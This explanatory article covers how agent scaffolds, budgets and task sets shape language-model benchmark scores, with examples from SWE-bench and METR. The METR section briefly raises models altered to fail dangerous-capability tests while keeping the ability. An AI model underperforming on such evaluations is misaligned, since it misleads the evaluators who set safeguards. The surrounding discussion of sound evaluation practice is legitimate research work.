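# Custom scaffolds and benchmark overfitting in measuring what language models can do

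## Why the same model gets different scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for deciding which attempts succeed. Researchers run a language model on the tasks and report the share it solves, called the pass rate. When each task is a single question, the model answers it and a script compares the answer with a key. Many newer benchmarks consist of longer jobs, such as repairing a program or placing an order on a website. A language model cannot do such a job alone, because it only takes in and produces text. Another program has to present the job, carry out the commands the model writes, return the results and decide when to stop. That program is the scaffold (many writers call it a "harness" or "agent harness"), and a model working inside a scaffold is an agent.

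Changing the scaffold can greatly change a model's score, even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports an early and extreme case in which GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a set of programming tasks in one scaffold and 28.3% of the same set in another.

### One coding task from start to finish

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected 2,294 problems that the developers of 12 Python projects had already solved. Each problem pairs an issue (a user's bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub) with the code change that resolved it. OpenAI later had professional developers screen a large sample of these problems and, together with the benchmark's creators, kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. That set is now less useful for measuring the newest models, because scores have climbed above 80%, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying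 evals for AI agents*. The format is still widely used, and *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists later versions for Java, for several other languages and for issues that include images.

One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS`, given the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, crashed because the variable `kern` was used before it had a value. The benchmark supplies this report and the repository (all the project's files) from before the bug was fixed.

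Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests many models under one set-up, documents its scaffold well in *SWE-bench Verified*, where it also marks the benchmark as "Flawed". The scaffold starts with a prompt that contains the bug report, a description of the repository, a list of the available tools, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may use, and an instruction to leave the tests alone. The model replies with an action, perhaps a shell command that searches the files for `kernS`. The scaffold runs the command inside a sealed container without network access, adds the output and the number of tokens remaining to the conversation, and calls the model again. In a typical run, the model would then open the file, reproduce the crash, change a few lines and try the user's example again. Finally, it submits its work as a patch, a file that records which lines to change.

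The attempt then goes to the grader, the program or person that decides whether it solved the task. Here the grader is a program. It applies the patch and runs a test that SymPy's developers wrote along with their own repair. The test calls `kernS` on the user's text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x−1). It fails on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. The grader also runs tests that passed before the patch and should still pass, a median of 51 per task in the original benchmark, to catch patches that break something else. The attempt gets credit only if every test passes. The grader's tests are hidden, meaning the model never sees them during its run, whereas the visible tests are already in the repository and the model may run them as often as it likes.

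SymPy's test matches the bug report closely, but other tests do not. For a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, OpenAI found a hidden test that required a warning message in exact words that appeared nowhere in the issue. The developers had agreed on those words in a discussion the model could not see. A competent fix fails this test, so the grader also affects the pass rate.

### The parts of a scaffold

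SWE-bench's repositories average 438,000 lines of code, and the developers' own fixes change about 33. No model reads the whole repository at once, so something has to determine which lines it sees. The model also retains nothing from one call to the next. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts this more formally, explaining that the model has no direct access to the state of the work and receives only the text that the scaffold constructs from that state. The scaffold can therefore matter a lot, even though it contains no intelligence of its own.

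The first SWE-bench experiments used no tools and no loop, but changing the code in the prompt still tripled Claude 2's score. When a search program picked the files for the prompt and the model wrote its patch in one attempt, it solved 1.96% of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues instead supplied the files that the developers had edited, it solved 4.8%, and when they cut those files down to the code around the edited lines, it solved 5.9%. An engineer would not have that information, and the experimenters used it only for analysis.

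A modern scaffold has more parts, and each embodies a decision that somebody made:

- The prompt states the job and may add a method for doing it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, compare a scaffold whose prompt runs to about 200 words with another whose 2,000 words include worked examples and a planning procedure.
- The tools fix what the model can do. A bare command line is enough for SWE-bench. Some scaffolds add a file viewer, a search tool or an editor that rejects faulty code.
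- Memory covers what the scaffold keeps when the conversation outgrows the model's input limit. It may drop the oldest messages, summarise them, or store them for later search.
- The control loop calls the model, reads its reply, runs the action and returns the result.
- Retries settle what happens after a failure. If the model's command has a misplaced comma, Zhu and colleagues note, a strict scaffold records a failed call and a lenient one repairs the command and carries on.
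- The stopping rule ends the run, at the model's own signal or at a limit.

The parts of a scaffold can be very small. In mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately plain scaffold, a badly formed reply or a command that takes too long adds an error message to the conversation so that the model can try again. The blog post *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) explains that only a submission or an exhausted limit ends the run. The people who run SWE-bench use this scaffold for a separate leaderboard that compares models. They give every model the same simple loop and a command line, and state that they do not tune the set-up to reach higher scores. Even a scaffold this minimal suits some models better than others.

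Every test also uses a second piece of software, which is easy to confuse with the scaffold because both are called harnesses. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, or scaffold, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which starts the runs, records them, grades the results and adds them up. A company could use the scaffold on its own code, but the grading software would be no use there because nobody has written hidden tests for bugs that are still unfixed. The two harnesses can share code, and one release may change both.

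### Four things behind one number

It helps to write the score with everything it depends on:

S(m, h, T, b)

Here m is the model, h the scaffold, T the task set and b the budget. T includes the environment in which each task runs and the grader that judges it. The budget is whatever limits the effort: tokens, steps, time, money or number of attempts. If p(m, h, t, b) is the chance that the agent solves task t, then S is the average of p over all tasks in T:

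S(m, h, T, b) = (1/|T|) · Σ p(m, h, t, b), summed over the tasks t in T.

A published pass rate estimates this average, often from a single run per task. An announcement that a model scores 70% on a benchmark specifies m, only partly specifies T, and usually omits h and b.

Even the set of tasks, T, can vary under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines, and it notes that the published GPT-5 result uses 477. Those omissions probably affect scores much less than the move from the original SWE-bench to the Verified subset did. In the best open scaffold OpenAI tried, that move raised GPT-4o's score from 16% to 33.2%, partly because reviewers had removed tasks that no one could fairly solve and partly because the remaining tasks were easier.

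A larger budget also raises the score of any model that sometimes fails. An agent with an even chance of solving a task on one attempt has a seven-in-eight chance of solving it at least once in three (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). Researchers call the first figure pass@1 and the second pass@3, and a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the agent. Limits on a single attempt also affect scores if models reach them. Epoch AI allows two million fresh tokens per task and reports that models reach this limit only in odd cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

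The best recent evidence on h comes from Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, who ran ten models in seven scaffolds on the same 274 office and programming tasks, with the same limits on turns. Their main score gives credit for finished parts of a task, so it is not a pass rate. For nine of the models the gap between the best and the worst scaffold lay between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For the tenth, the small model Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points. The order of the models moved as well:

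| Model | In Claude Code | In OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.7 | 69.0 |

DeepSeek's model scores clearly higher than the other in Claude Code, but the two are level in OpenCode. Which scaffold is better therefore depends on the model. One reason is that a model may handle some tools badly for reasons that have little to do with the task. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that some models often could not call the tools in their set-up at all, which ended the attempt. One version of DeepSeek R1 scored 33% in that set-up, while its developer reported 57.6% with another scaffold.

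Some score gaps between scaffolds are noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a trial of 15 customer-service tasks in which changing only the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by 0.267, or four tasks. The noise in a single run was 0.133, or two tasks, so the paper presents the result as only a rough estimate. The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. It found 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates are wide but do not overlap.

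Scores are even harder to interpret when several parts of the setup change at once. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold (h), task environments (part of T) and token limits (b) together, and scores rose significantly with the model (m) unchanged. Anyone who compared one model's old score with another's new score would credit the second model with gains that came from Epoch AI's upgrades.

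### How a scaffold can overfit

Besides helping or hindering a model, a scaffold can contain knowledge of the test. Overfitting, an idea from machine learning, helps explain this case. A learning system overfits when its improvement on the examples it learned from does not carry over to the examples it is supposed to handle. The standard check is to test the system on examples held back from training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) did this with CoinRun, a video game whose levels a program generates at random. The researchers trained game-playing agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did much better on the familiar levels than on the new ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000.

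The same division applies to tasks when building a scaffold. The builder may study development tasks while improving the scaffold, but doesn't see the held-out tasks, which are used only for the final score. Held-out tasks are easy to confuse with hidden tests. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model during a run, but nothing in it is held out from the scaffold's builder, because anyone can download the tests and the developers' fixes.

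The simplest case of overfitting is a lookup table. Suppose a scaffold stores all 2,294 SWE-bench issues with the patches the developers wrote, finds each incoming issue in its list, and submits the stored patch. It would score 100% or very near it with any model, since it never needs to call the model. It would have nothing to submit for the next bug that a SymPy user reports. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. Test material can also leak into a model's training data, which is called contamination. The paper argues that overfitting is the more serious problem for agent benchmarks, because a builder can write the answers directly into the scaffold, while contamination only exposes the model to them.

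Developers can easily overfit an agent to a benchmark, though nobody goes as far as submitting a lookup table. *AI Agents That Matter* examines STeP, then the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six kinds of website. Several tasks require visiting a user's profile on a copy of the forum Reddit, and STeP has a rule that adds `/user/` and the user's name to the current address. The rule fails if the site changes its address format, and it fails on any site that uses a different one. This design was reasonable for STeP's developers, who wanted to combine ready-made routines for tasks known in advance. But leaderboard readers would have been misled if they took STeP's 35.8% as the pass rate to expect on unfamiliar websites.

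In cases like this, the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while the builder improves the scaffold. He runs it on the tasks, reads the records of the failures, changes a prompt or a tool, runs it again and keeps the change if the score goes up. This is a training procedure in which a person (or, increasingly, another program) replaces the usual algorithm, and the improvements are stored in h. Suppose he notices that many attempts fail because the model runs the tests of Django, a web framework, incorrectly, and he adds a sentence to the prompt explaining how to run them. The score may well rise, since nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, according to Brand and Denain. The added sentence is true and would help anyone who works on Django, but it wouldn't help with other software. Whether this counts as overfitting depends on what the score is meant to measure.

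Chance alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose ten versions of a scaffold are equally good, and each has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. Their scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of five points, and the best of the ten will average about 58%. A builder who keeps that version gains nothing, because it should score about 50% on new tasks or on the same tasks run again.

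It is often hard to tell why a change to a scaffold raises a score. SWE-agent, a scaffold that many groups have used on SWE-bench, has an editing tool with a built-in linter, a program that checks code for errors without running it. If the pass rate goes up after a builder adds such a tool, the model may already have been able to fix those bugs but failed because of typing mistakes. The linter may also be doing part of the work that the model can't do, or the builder may have designed the tool around failures he saw in these particular tasks. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from the pass rate alone. How much this matters depends on whether the score is meant to describe the model under common conditions, the most it can do with good tools, or a product as its users get it.

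## Deciding what the score should describe

Anyone who runs an agent benchmark has to decide what the score is for before choosing a scaffold, because a set-up that suits one purpose can spoil another. If the tasks T and the budget b stay fixed, the score depends only on the model and the scaffold, so S(m, h, T, b) shortens to S(m, h). People who publish such scores usually want one of these quantities:

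- the model under common conditions, S(m, h₀), where h₀ is a minimal scaffold that every model gets;
- the most the model can do with good tools, which is the maximum of S(m, h) over many scaffolds h;
- a product as its users get it, S(m, h) for the one scaffold h that the product contains.

Different scores serve different decisions. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method produced a better model needs scores measured under common conditions. A safety team deciding what safeguards a model needs before release wants the highest score the model can reach, and a company buying a coding assistant wants the product's score. *AI Agents That Matter* separates the researcher's case from the buyer's, calling the first a scientific question and the second an engineering question. It adds that prices belong only in the buyer's comparison, because they fall over time and would make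 old and new research results hard to compare.

### The model under common conditions

The people who run SWE-bench call the elaborate scaffolds on their main leaderboard "totally valid solutions" to the problem of fixing GitHub issues. They added the mini-SWE-agent leaderboard because they had originally wanted to compare language models, which they couldn't do with the main leaderboard.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose model m₁ ran in scaffold h₁ and model m₂ in scaffold h₂. The gap between their scores is

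S(m₁, h₁) − S(m₂, h₂) = [S(m₁, h₁) − S(m₂, h₁)] + [S(m₂, h₁) − S(m₂, h₂)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models in the same scaffold, and the second is the difference between the scaffolds with the same model. Two published scores give only the sum of the two. If both models run in h₀, the second bracket is zero and any remaining gap, apart from noise, comes from the models.

Several independent testers have adopted this design. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, says it runs every model in Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and avoids the developers' own scaffolds for fairness. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has a similar set-up because developers use different methods to get the SWE-bench results they report. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that tailoring the scaffold to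 each model "risks hill-climbing on the evaluation", which means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score. The model that got the most tuning would then tend to score highest.

Critics of this approach deny that a minimal scaffold is neutral. Developers train their models with particular tools and formats for calling them. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a scaffold can therefore suit one model and hamper another before either has begun to reason about the task. Zhang and colleagues likewise argue that any standard scaffold contains design choices that interact with the model. On this view, running every model in h₀ can still favour some models over others.

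There is good evidence that such mismatches occur even in the software that only carries messages to and from the model. Many testers reach all models through OpenAI's widely supported ChatCompletions interface. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified through its newer interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a gain of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a benchmark of conversations with simulated customers, when testers use MiniMax's own interface. Both figures come from companies with an interest in high scores, but a 23-point difference would change the rankings on most leaderboards.

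Even the maintainers of a minimal scaffold have to make these choices. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted the model's command from its ordinary text. Version 2 receives the command as a tool call, a structured message that many models can now produce. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. Each version treats all models alike, but a model with little training in tool calls would presumably do better with version 1.

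The objection is easy to overstate, though. If training with particular tools mattered most, a model should usually score highest in its developer's own product. The leaderboard entries that Gorinova and colleagues collected for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs, don't fit that prediction. Anthropic's own Claude Code had the lowest score of the nine scaffolds, 58.0%, while the plain Terminus 2 reached 62.9%. The margins of error on those two scores overlap, so the two scaffolds may perform equally well, but the scores show no advantage for Claude Code.

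Defenders of common conditions can also concede that h₀ doesn't bring out the best in every model and still keep their scores. The SWE-bench maintainers claim only to show how well models do with a command line and a problem, which is a fair description of what they measure. Readers go wrong when they assume the ranking would hold in any scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed scaffold for this limited claim, provided the testers disclose it, and otherwise want every model run with several scaffolds.

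It also seems reasonable to vary how the scaffold connects to each model while keeping the strategy fixed. Epoch AI does roughly this when it warns against customised scaffolds but recommends the interface that suits each developer's models. A useful test is whether the tester could have justified the change without looking at any benchmark task. Using the message format in a model's documentation passes, but adding a line to the prompt because the model often doesn't run Django's tests fails, since the tester learned of the problem from the tasks.

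### The most the model can do

For safety evaluators, a score that is too low can be worse than one that is too high. Suppose a model could break into computer networks but fails a test of that ability because the scaffold cuts off the instructions given to the model. Its developer may then release it with weak safeguards, and somebody with a better scaffold may discover the ability.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gives three reasons in its guidelines for active elicitation, in which the evaluator works to make the model succeed. First, outsiders may steal the model, or its developer may publish the weights, and others could then train it further. Second, even if the weights stay secure, users will try many prompts and tools, and it is "hard to upper-bound what might be possible" with them. Third, a developer might have altered the model to fail the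 test while keeping the ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to get away with. METR therefore wants evaluators to use the best available scaffold, and the best-performing version if there are several. It limits the target to what "plausible amounts" of improvement could reach, and calls its recommendations informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

The maximum score over all scaffolds is useless as a target, because a scaffold that looks up stored answers would always reach it. The maximum is meaningful only over an admissible set H, which excludes every scaffold that contains knowledge of the test tasks. An evaluator who wants this maximum therefore tunes the scaffold on development tasks and takes the final score from held-out tasks.

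Nobody can try every scaffold in H either. An evaluator who tries k of them learns at most

max S(m, hᵢ) over the k scaffolds tried ≤ max S(m, h) over all h in H

The highest score found across scaffolds tends to rise with the effort spent looking for a good one. A team with a month and a large budget will usually find a better scaffold than a team with an afternoon, so a maximum score is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into it. Maximum scores are also a poor basis for ranking models when one model got more of that effort. Although a high score can show that a model has an ability, we can't conclude from a low score that the ability is absent, because another scaffold might bring it out.

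The inequality holds for true pass rates, but evaluators have only estimates, so luck inflates the best of k scores just as it inflates the best score among ten equally good scaffolds. The evaluator has to run the chosen scaffold again on tasks that weren't used to choose it before calling the new score a lower bound, and even that score has ordinary sampling error.

To address the problem of effort, METR has evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and allow a safety margin for improvements they haven't found. Ideally, a second team would then try to beat the score. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR also relied on the model's reasoning records and on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and expected capabilities. That made its finding of low risk less dependent on having found the best scaffold, but it required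 more trust in OpenAI.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, objected that METR ran models in its own scaffold and left out the coding products Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The critic believed that those products accounted for much of the recent progress in real work, but acknowledged that METR might be interested only in the models themselves. Someone from METR replied in the comments that it had tested both products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a further check, in which neither product appeared to beat METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

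That is a good reply to the critic, who had called METR's scaffold almost certainly worse. But the comparison covers only two products, two models and one set of tasks, and a scaffold that nobody has tried could still do better. The exchange also shows that one scaffold can serve two purposes. METR's defaults give a common basis for comparing models, and when well-funded rivals fail to beat them, the scores become more believable as estimates of the most a model can do.

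### A product as its users get it

Dan Luu, an engineer who writes about benchmarking, says he tested with Codex because most people who use an agent never use the bare model directly. He wanted to know whether coding agents do better in statically typed languages such as Rust or in dynamically typed ones such as Ruby. In one experiment, he gave GPT-5.6 Sol the specification of the compression format zstd and had it write a complete decoder in many languages, at both the medium and "ultra" effort settings.

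Other people had said that ultra shouldn't be measured and that tests should use a very thin scaffold, because ultra belongs to the scaffold and not to the model. Luu understands why people who build models or scaffolds would want to measure them separately. But many users will run Codex or Claude Code with the built-in features, and to them, he writes, the distinction "isn't really relevant". His results give some support to measuring ultra. At medium effort the dynamic languages looked better on the zstd task, while at ultra the results were mixed and a couple of static languages came out on top. Leaving out ultra would have given a Codex user the wrong impression. Luu calls the experiment quick and probably flawed, and it would take many more tasks to settle the question about languages.

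Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the software company Tessl, go further and argue that in coding benchmarks "the unit being measured is not the unit being used in practice". In their own system, NS2, one agent splits a requested feature into smaller issues, other agents write the code in separate sessions, and still others review and test it. A benchmark that runs one agent on one issue leaves out most of this process. Tessl has an interest in making this argument because it builds such systems, but the description of how people work with them is plausible.

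A product score also needs suitable tasks, because a buyer who gets h exactly right can still be misled by T. Fullscript, a health-software company, wanted to know which combination of model, scaffold and added instructions worked best for developers on its own repository, and concluded in *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* that public benchmarks couldn't settle it. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu considered DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks on which GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%. Going largely by the tasks' names and languages, he found only one that vaguely resembled anything he had done in the past year, and he called the score meaningless for him personally.

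Buyers also care about cost. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the research institute imec, reports that the choice among popular scaffolds affected success on coding tasks less than imec had expected, but that the combination of scaffold and model could double the cost of a solved task, from $0.35 to $0.70. A researcher comparing models might ignore that difference, but it could decide the purchase for a company with thousands of tasks a month.

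A product score is little help in predicting how the same model would perform in another product, and it may not measure much about the model at all. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives an extreme example in which a benchmark's production scaffold controlled so much of the output that all 21 pairs of models produced byte-identical payloads, and every model tied. If that scaffold were a product, its score would be useful to a customer, who could save money by running it with the cheapest model, but worthless for comparing models. Zhang and colleagues accept that improvements to a scaffold are real gains for whoever deploys it, and object only when people read the resulting scores as a ranking of models.

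Product scores also go out of date because makers update their scaffolds often. Luu found that the runs in another author's comparison of programming languages used Claude Code versions ranging from 2.1.66 to 2.1.68. He thought that difference was probably minor, but a larger update could change the score even if the product and model names stayed the same.

### Improving a tool and measuring a model

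Builders and measurers often run the same tasks and look at the same pass rate, but builders want to eliminate the failures they find. Osmani writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that every feature of a scaffold supplies some behaviour that the model can't deliver alone, and that the right scaffold for a codebase depends on its history of failures. This is sensible engineering, but someone measuring the model under common conditions has to leave the same failures in place, since they are part of what distinguishes one model from another.

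Some tests that builders use would make no sense as measurements of a model. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends small, fast checks on single actions, such as whether the agent uses web search when a user asks about live weather. A developer who changes the prompt or switches models can see at once whether something has broken. Passing every check shows that the tool still behaves as its makers intended, which is a much narrower claim than that it can solve a given share of tasks.

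A builder who uses the same tasks to improve a scaffold and to measure it risks overfitting. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains a series of reasoning benchmarks, guards against this by telling developers in its *Official Testing Policy* that its evaluations are not a tool for repeated improvement. The policy also keeps results from a minimal scaffold separate from results that use developers' own memory features, because the two measure different things.

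### What each target permits

The choice of target settles most arguments about whether a given tool or prompt is fair:

| Target | Tools | Tuning | May tuning differ by model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under common conditions | A few general ones, the same for every model | General repairs only, with no attempt to raise scores | No, apart from the technical connection to the model |
| Most the model can do | Anything useful that contains no knowledge of the test tasks | As much as the evaluator can afford, on development tasks | Yes, with the effort on each model reported |
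| Product as users get it | Exactly those that users get | Whatever the maker did before release, and none by the tester | Yes, because each product comes with its own |

Whether a custom linter is fair can depend on what the score is meant to describe. Suppose a team reads its agent's failed attempts and notices that model A often writes code that uses a variable before giving it a value, the same fault that caused the `kernS` crash in SymPy. The team adds a linter that rejects such edits and explains the error to the model. Without the linter, model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and fails six others because of this mistake. Model B, from another developer, solves 63 and fails one because of it. Suppose also that with the linter, both models solve all the tasks they had failed for this reason.

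If the team sells its agent with the linter switched on, 66% is an accurate product score, since customers get the linter too. It would be false if the team switched the linter on only for the benchmark. The team also has to measure the product score on the version it sells, with the settings customers normally use.

The linter is also acceptable if the team wants to measure the most that model A can do, provided that the failures the team studied came from development tasks. A check for undefined variables is useful in almost any Python project, so it will probably help on held-out tasks too. If the team had read failures from the test tasks and written rules for the projects in them, the 66% might overstate what the model can do on other code, and the team would need new tasks to find out.

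A comparison under common conditions must exclude the linter. Giving it only to model A moves that model from behind, 60 to 63, to ahead, 66 to 63, though neither model has changed. Giving it to both models still favors model A, which leads 66 to 64, because the team designed the linter around model A's mistakes. If the team had studied model B's failures first, it would have built a different tool, and model B might have stayed ahead.

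## What linters, edit tools and test suites do to a score

The linter in the last example fixed every attempt that would have failed because of one kind of mistake. Real tools rarely do that well, because a linter, edit tool or test suite removes one problem and the attempt can still fail at the next. The gain in pass rate therefore depends on how often the model ran into the first problem, and on how often those attempts succeed once it is removed.

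### Linters

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement in *SWE-agent*. They had noticed that GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, worked badly with a plain Linux command line, which had no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and gave no warning after a bad edit. Their scaffold, also called SWE-agent, added a few commands for searching a project, a viewer that shows 100 numbered lines of a file at a time, and an edit command that replaces a range of those lines.

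When the model sends an edit, the scaffold's edit command applies it and runs flake8, a standard Python linter, with only eight rules switched on, covering faults such as syntax errors, wrong indentation and undefined names. If flake8 finds nothing, the edit stays and the model sees the new lines. If it finds a fault, the scaffold undoes the edit and sends back the error and the code with and without the edit. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this message. The model could misjudge what had gone wrong when it didn't see the error, and it repeated the same command more often when it didn't see the rejected code.

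The linter thus detects and undoes a faulty edit at once, so the model doesn't have to. Without a linter, a model may not detect the error until a program crashes several steps later, and by then it may have built more edits on the broken code. GPT-4 Turbo often needed this help, with at least one edit failing in 51.7% of its runs on the full benchmark. Its attempts at an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after a single failed edit the rate fell to 57.2%.

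Yang and colleagues ran an ablation to find out what each part of the interface contributed. They changed or removed one part at a time and retested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bug fixes from SWE-bench.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete interface | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
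| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer limited to 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |

Removing the linter lowered the score by three points, or nine tasks, and removing the edit command as well lost another 14 tasks. When the scaffold showed search results one at a time, the model tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or space in its context window, and it solved fewer tasks than it did with no search commands at all.

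A gain of nine tasks is weak evidence for a general claim about linters, particularly as the researchers also report that individual tasks often flip between solved and unsolved from run to run. But the gain probably doesn't come from fitting the linter to these tasks, because the designers had studied hand-picked failures from SWE-bench's development split, which is separate from the 300 tasks in the table. They did design the interface for GPT-4 Turbo and ran the ablation only on that model, so the three-point gain is a result for one model from 2024.

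Stronger models make fewer syntax errors, so a linter should help them less. *LintEval* (2026), a benchmark in which models revise files to remove linter warnings, supports the claim about syntax errors. Code that would not build accounted for 40.8% of failures by Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, but only 10.5% of failures by GPT-5.4-mini.

Automatic checks on code edits may still matter with stronger models. *EviACT* (2026) describes a repair agent with three checks, including a compile gate that rejects any candidate repair that does not compile. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, the compile gate alone added 7.2 points to the pass rate, averaged over three runs. That is more than twice the gain from SWE-agent's linter, which was measured with a far weaker model. However, the figure comes from the system's developers, and a gate on whole repairs may do more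 than catch typing errors, since each rejection can send the agent back for another try.

The three checks in *EviACT* added 2.0, 7.2 and 6.8 points when used one at a time, which sums to 16.0, but all three together added only 12.7. Evidently, either of two checks was enough for some tasks. The gain from a linter therefore depends on what else is in the scaffold, and a figure measured in a bare scaffold will probably be too high for a rich one. The developers also tried an advisory version, which ran every check and reported the outcome but let the agent continue regardless. The version that enforced the checks solved more tasks at lower cost. Reporting only that a set-up used a linter is therefore incomplete, because a linter that blocks an edit can give a different score from one that only comments on it.

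### The most a linter can add

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without a linter, and 12 of its 50 failures are caused by syntax errors that stop the submitted code from running. A linter that catches syntax errors can't prevent the other 38 failures, so it can raise the score to at most 62%.

The real gain will almost certainly be smaller. Let n be the number of failures due to syntax errors, r the chance that the model manages to repair its edit after the warning, q the chance that the repaired program is then correct, and d the number of tasks that the linter costs. The expected gain is

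gain = n · r · q − d

The ceiling of 12 assumes that r and q both equal 1 and that d is 0. A rough guess at q is the model's success rate on the attempts that had no syntax error, which is 50 out of 88, or 57%. With that q, the gain is about 12 × 0.57 = 6.8 tasks if the model repairs every broken edit. If it repairs only 57.2% of them, as GPT-4 Turbo did after one failed edit, the gain falls to about 3.9 tasks and the score ends near 54%. This may still be too high, because a model probably makes more syntax errors on harder tasks, where it is also more likely to have misunderstood the problem.

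There is good evidence that q is well below 1. *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) tested a system that translates word problems into a formal modelling language. Giving the model that language's grammar cut compilation errors substantially, but many of the programs that now compiled gave wrong answers. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 attempted 50 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, five times each. On 19 of them, it submitted a patch every time but never solved the task. Llama 4 Maverick did the same on 33. Few of those patches are likely to contain a syntax error, so a linter would probably miss most of these failures.

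The value of r depends partly on how the warning is worded. The experiment with the modelling language compared a compiler that reported only "Syntax error", one that added the line number, and one that gave full diagnostics. Adding the line number made almost no difference, but full diagnostics improved results markedly. Two scaffolds with the same linter can therefore gain different amounts from it if they word its warnings differently.

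The last term, d, is easy to forget. Each rejected edit uses up tokens and steps. A linter can also reject code that works. One of SWE-agent's eight rules, E111, flags indentation that is not a multiple of four spaces, which Python itself accepts. A model may also break its code by repeatedly revising it to satisfy a linter. In *LintEval*, three rounds of linter feedback in a fixed mini-SWE-agent loop removed more warnings for all three models tested, but the share of programs that still worked fell slightly. Clearing warnings is the task in that benchmark, so the risk of breaking code is greater there than with a linter that checks only for broken syntax.

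The ceiling holds only if the count of 12 is complete. Some runs end because the model spent its whole budget trying to repair a broken file, and an analyst may classify these as "out of budget". Yang and colleagues had a second model sort SWE-agent's failures by cause and attributed 23.4% to chains of failed edits, even with the linter on. Using the ceiling as an argument therefore requires reading the failed runs, not only the final patches.

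### Edit tools

Before a linter can check an edit, the model has to express it in a form that the scaffold can apply. An agent might know exactly which line is wrong and what should replace it, and still fail at this step. Scaffolds use several formats:

| Format | What the model writes | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | The complete new file | High cost, and accidental changes elsewhere in the file |
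| Search and replace | The exact old text and the new text | The old text is misquoted, or occurs more than once |
| Diff or patch | Removed and added lines with their surroundings, in a strict notation | The notation or the surrounding lines are wrong |
| Line range | Two line numbers and the new text | The numbers point to the wrong lines |

The edit format determines how much the model has to copy or count, and a better one reduces that work. Can Bölük, a security researcher who maintains an open-source coding agent, measured how much this matters in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (February 2026), having designed a new format for the agent called hashline. When the model reads a file, each line comes with its number and a tag of two or three characters computed from its content. To change a line, the model cites the tag and writes the new text, without reproducing any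 old code. If the line has changed in the meantime, the tag should no longer match and the scaffold rejects the edit.

For his test, Bölük planted small bugs, such as a swapped operator or a missing early return, in random files from React, a widely used JavaScript library. Each task described the bug in plain English and usually named the function it was in. He ran 16 models on 180 tasks, three times each, with three edit tools: the patch format that OpenAI's Codex uses, search and replace, and hashline. An attempt succeeded if the resulting file matched the original.

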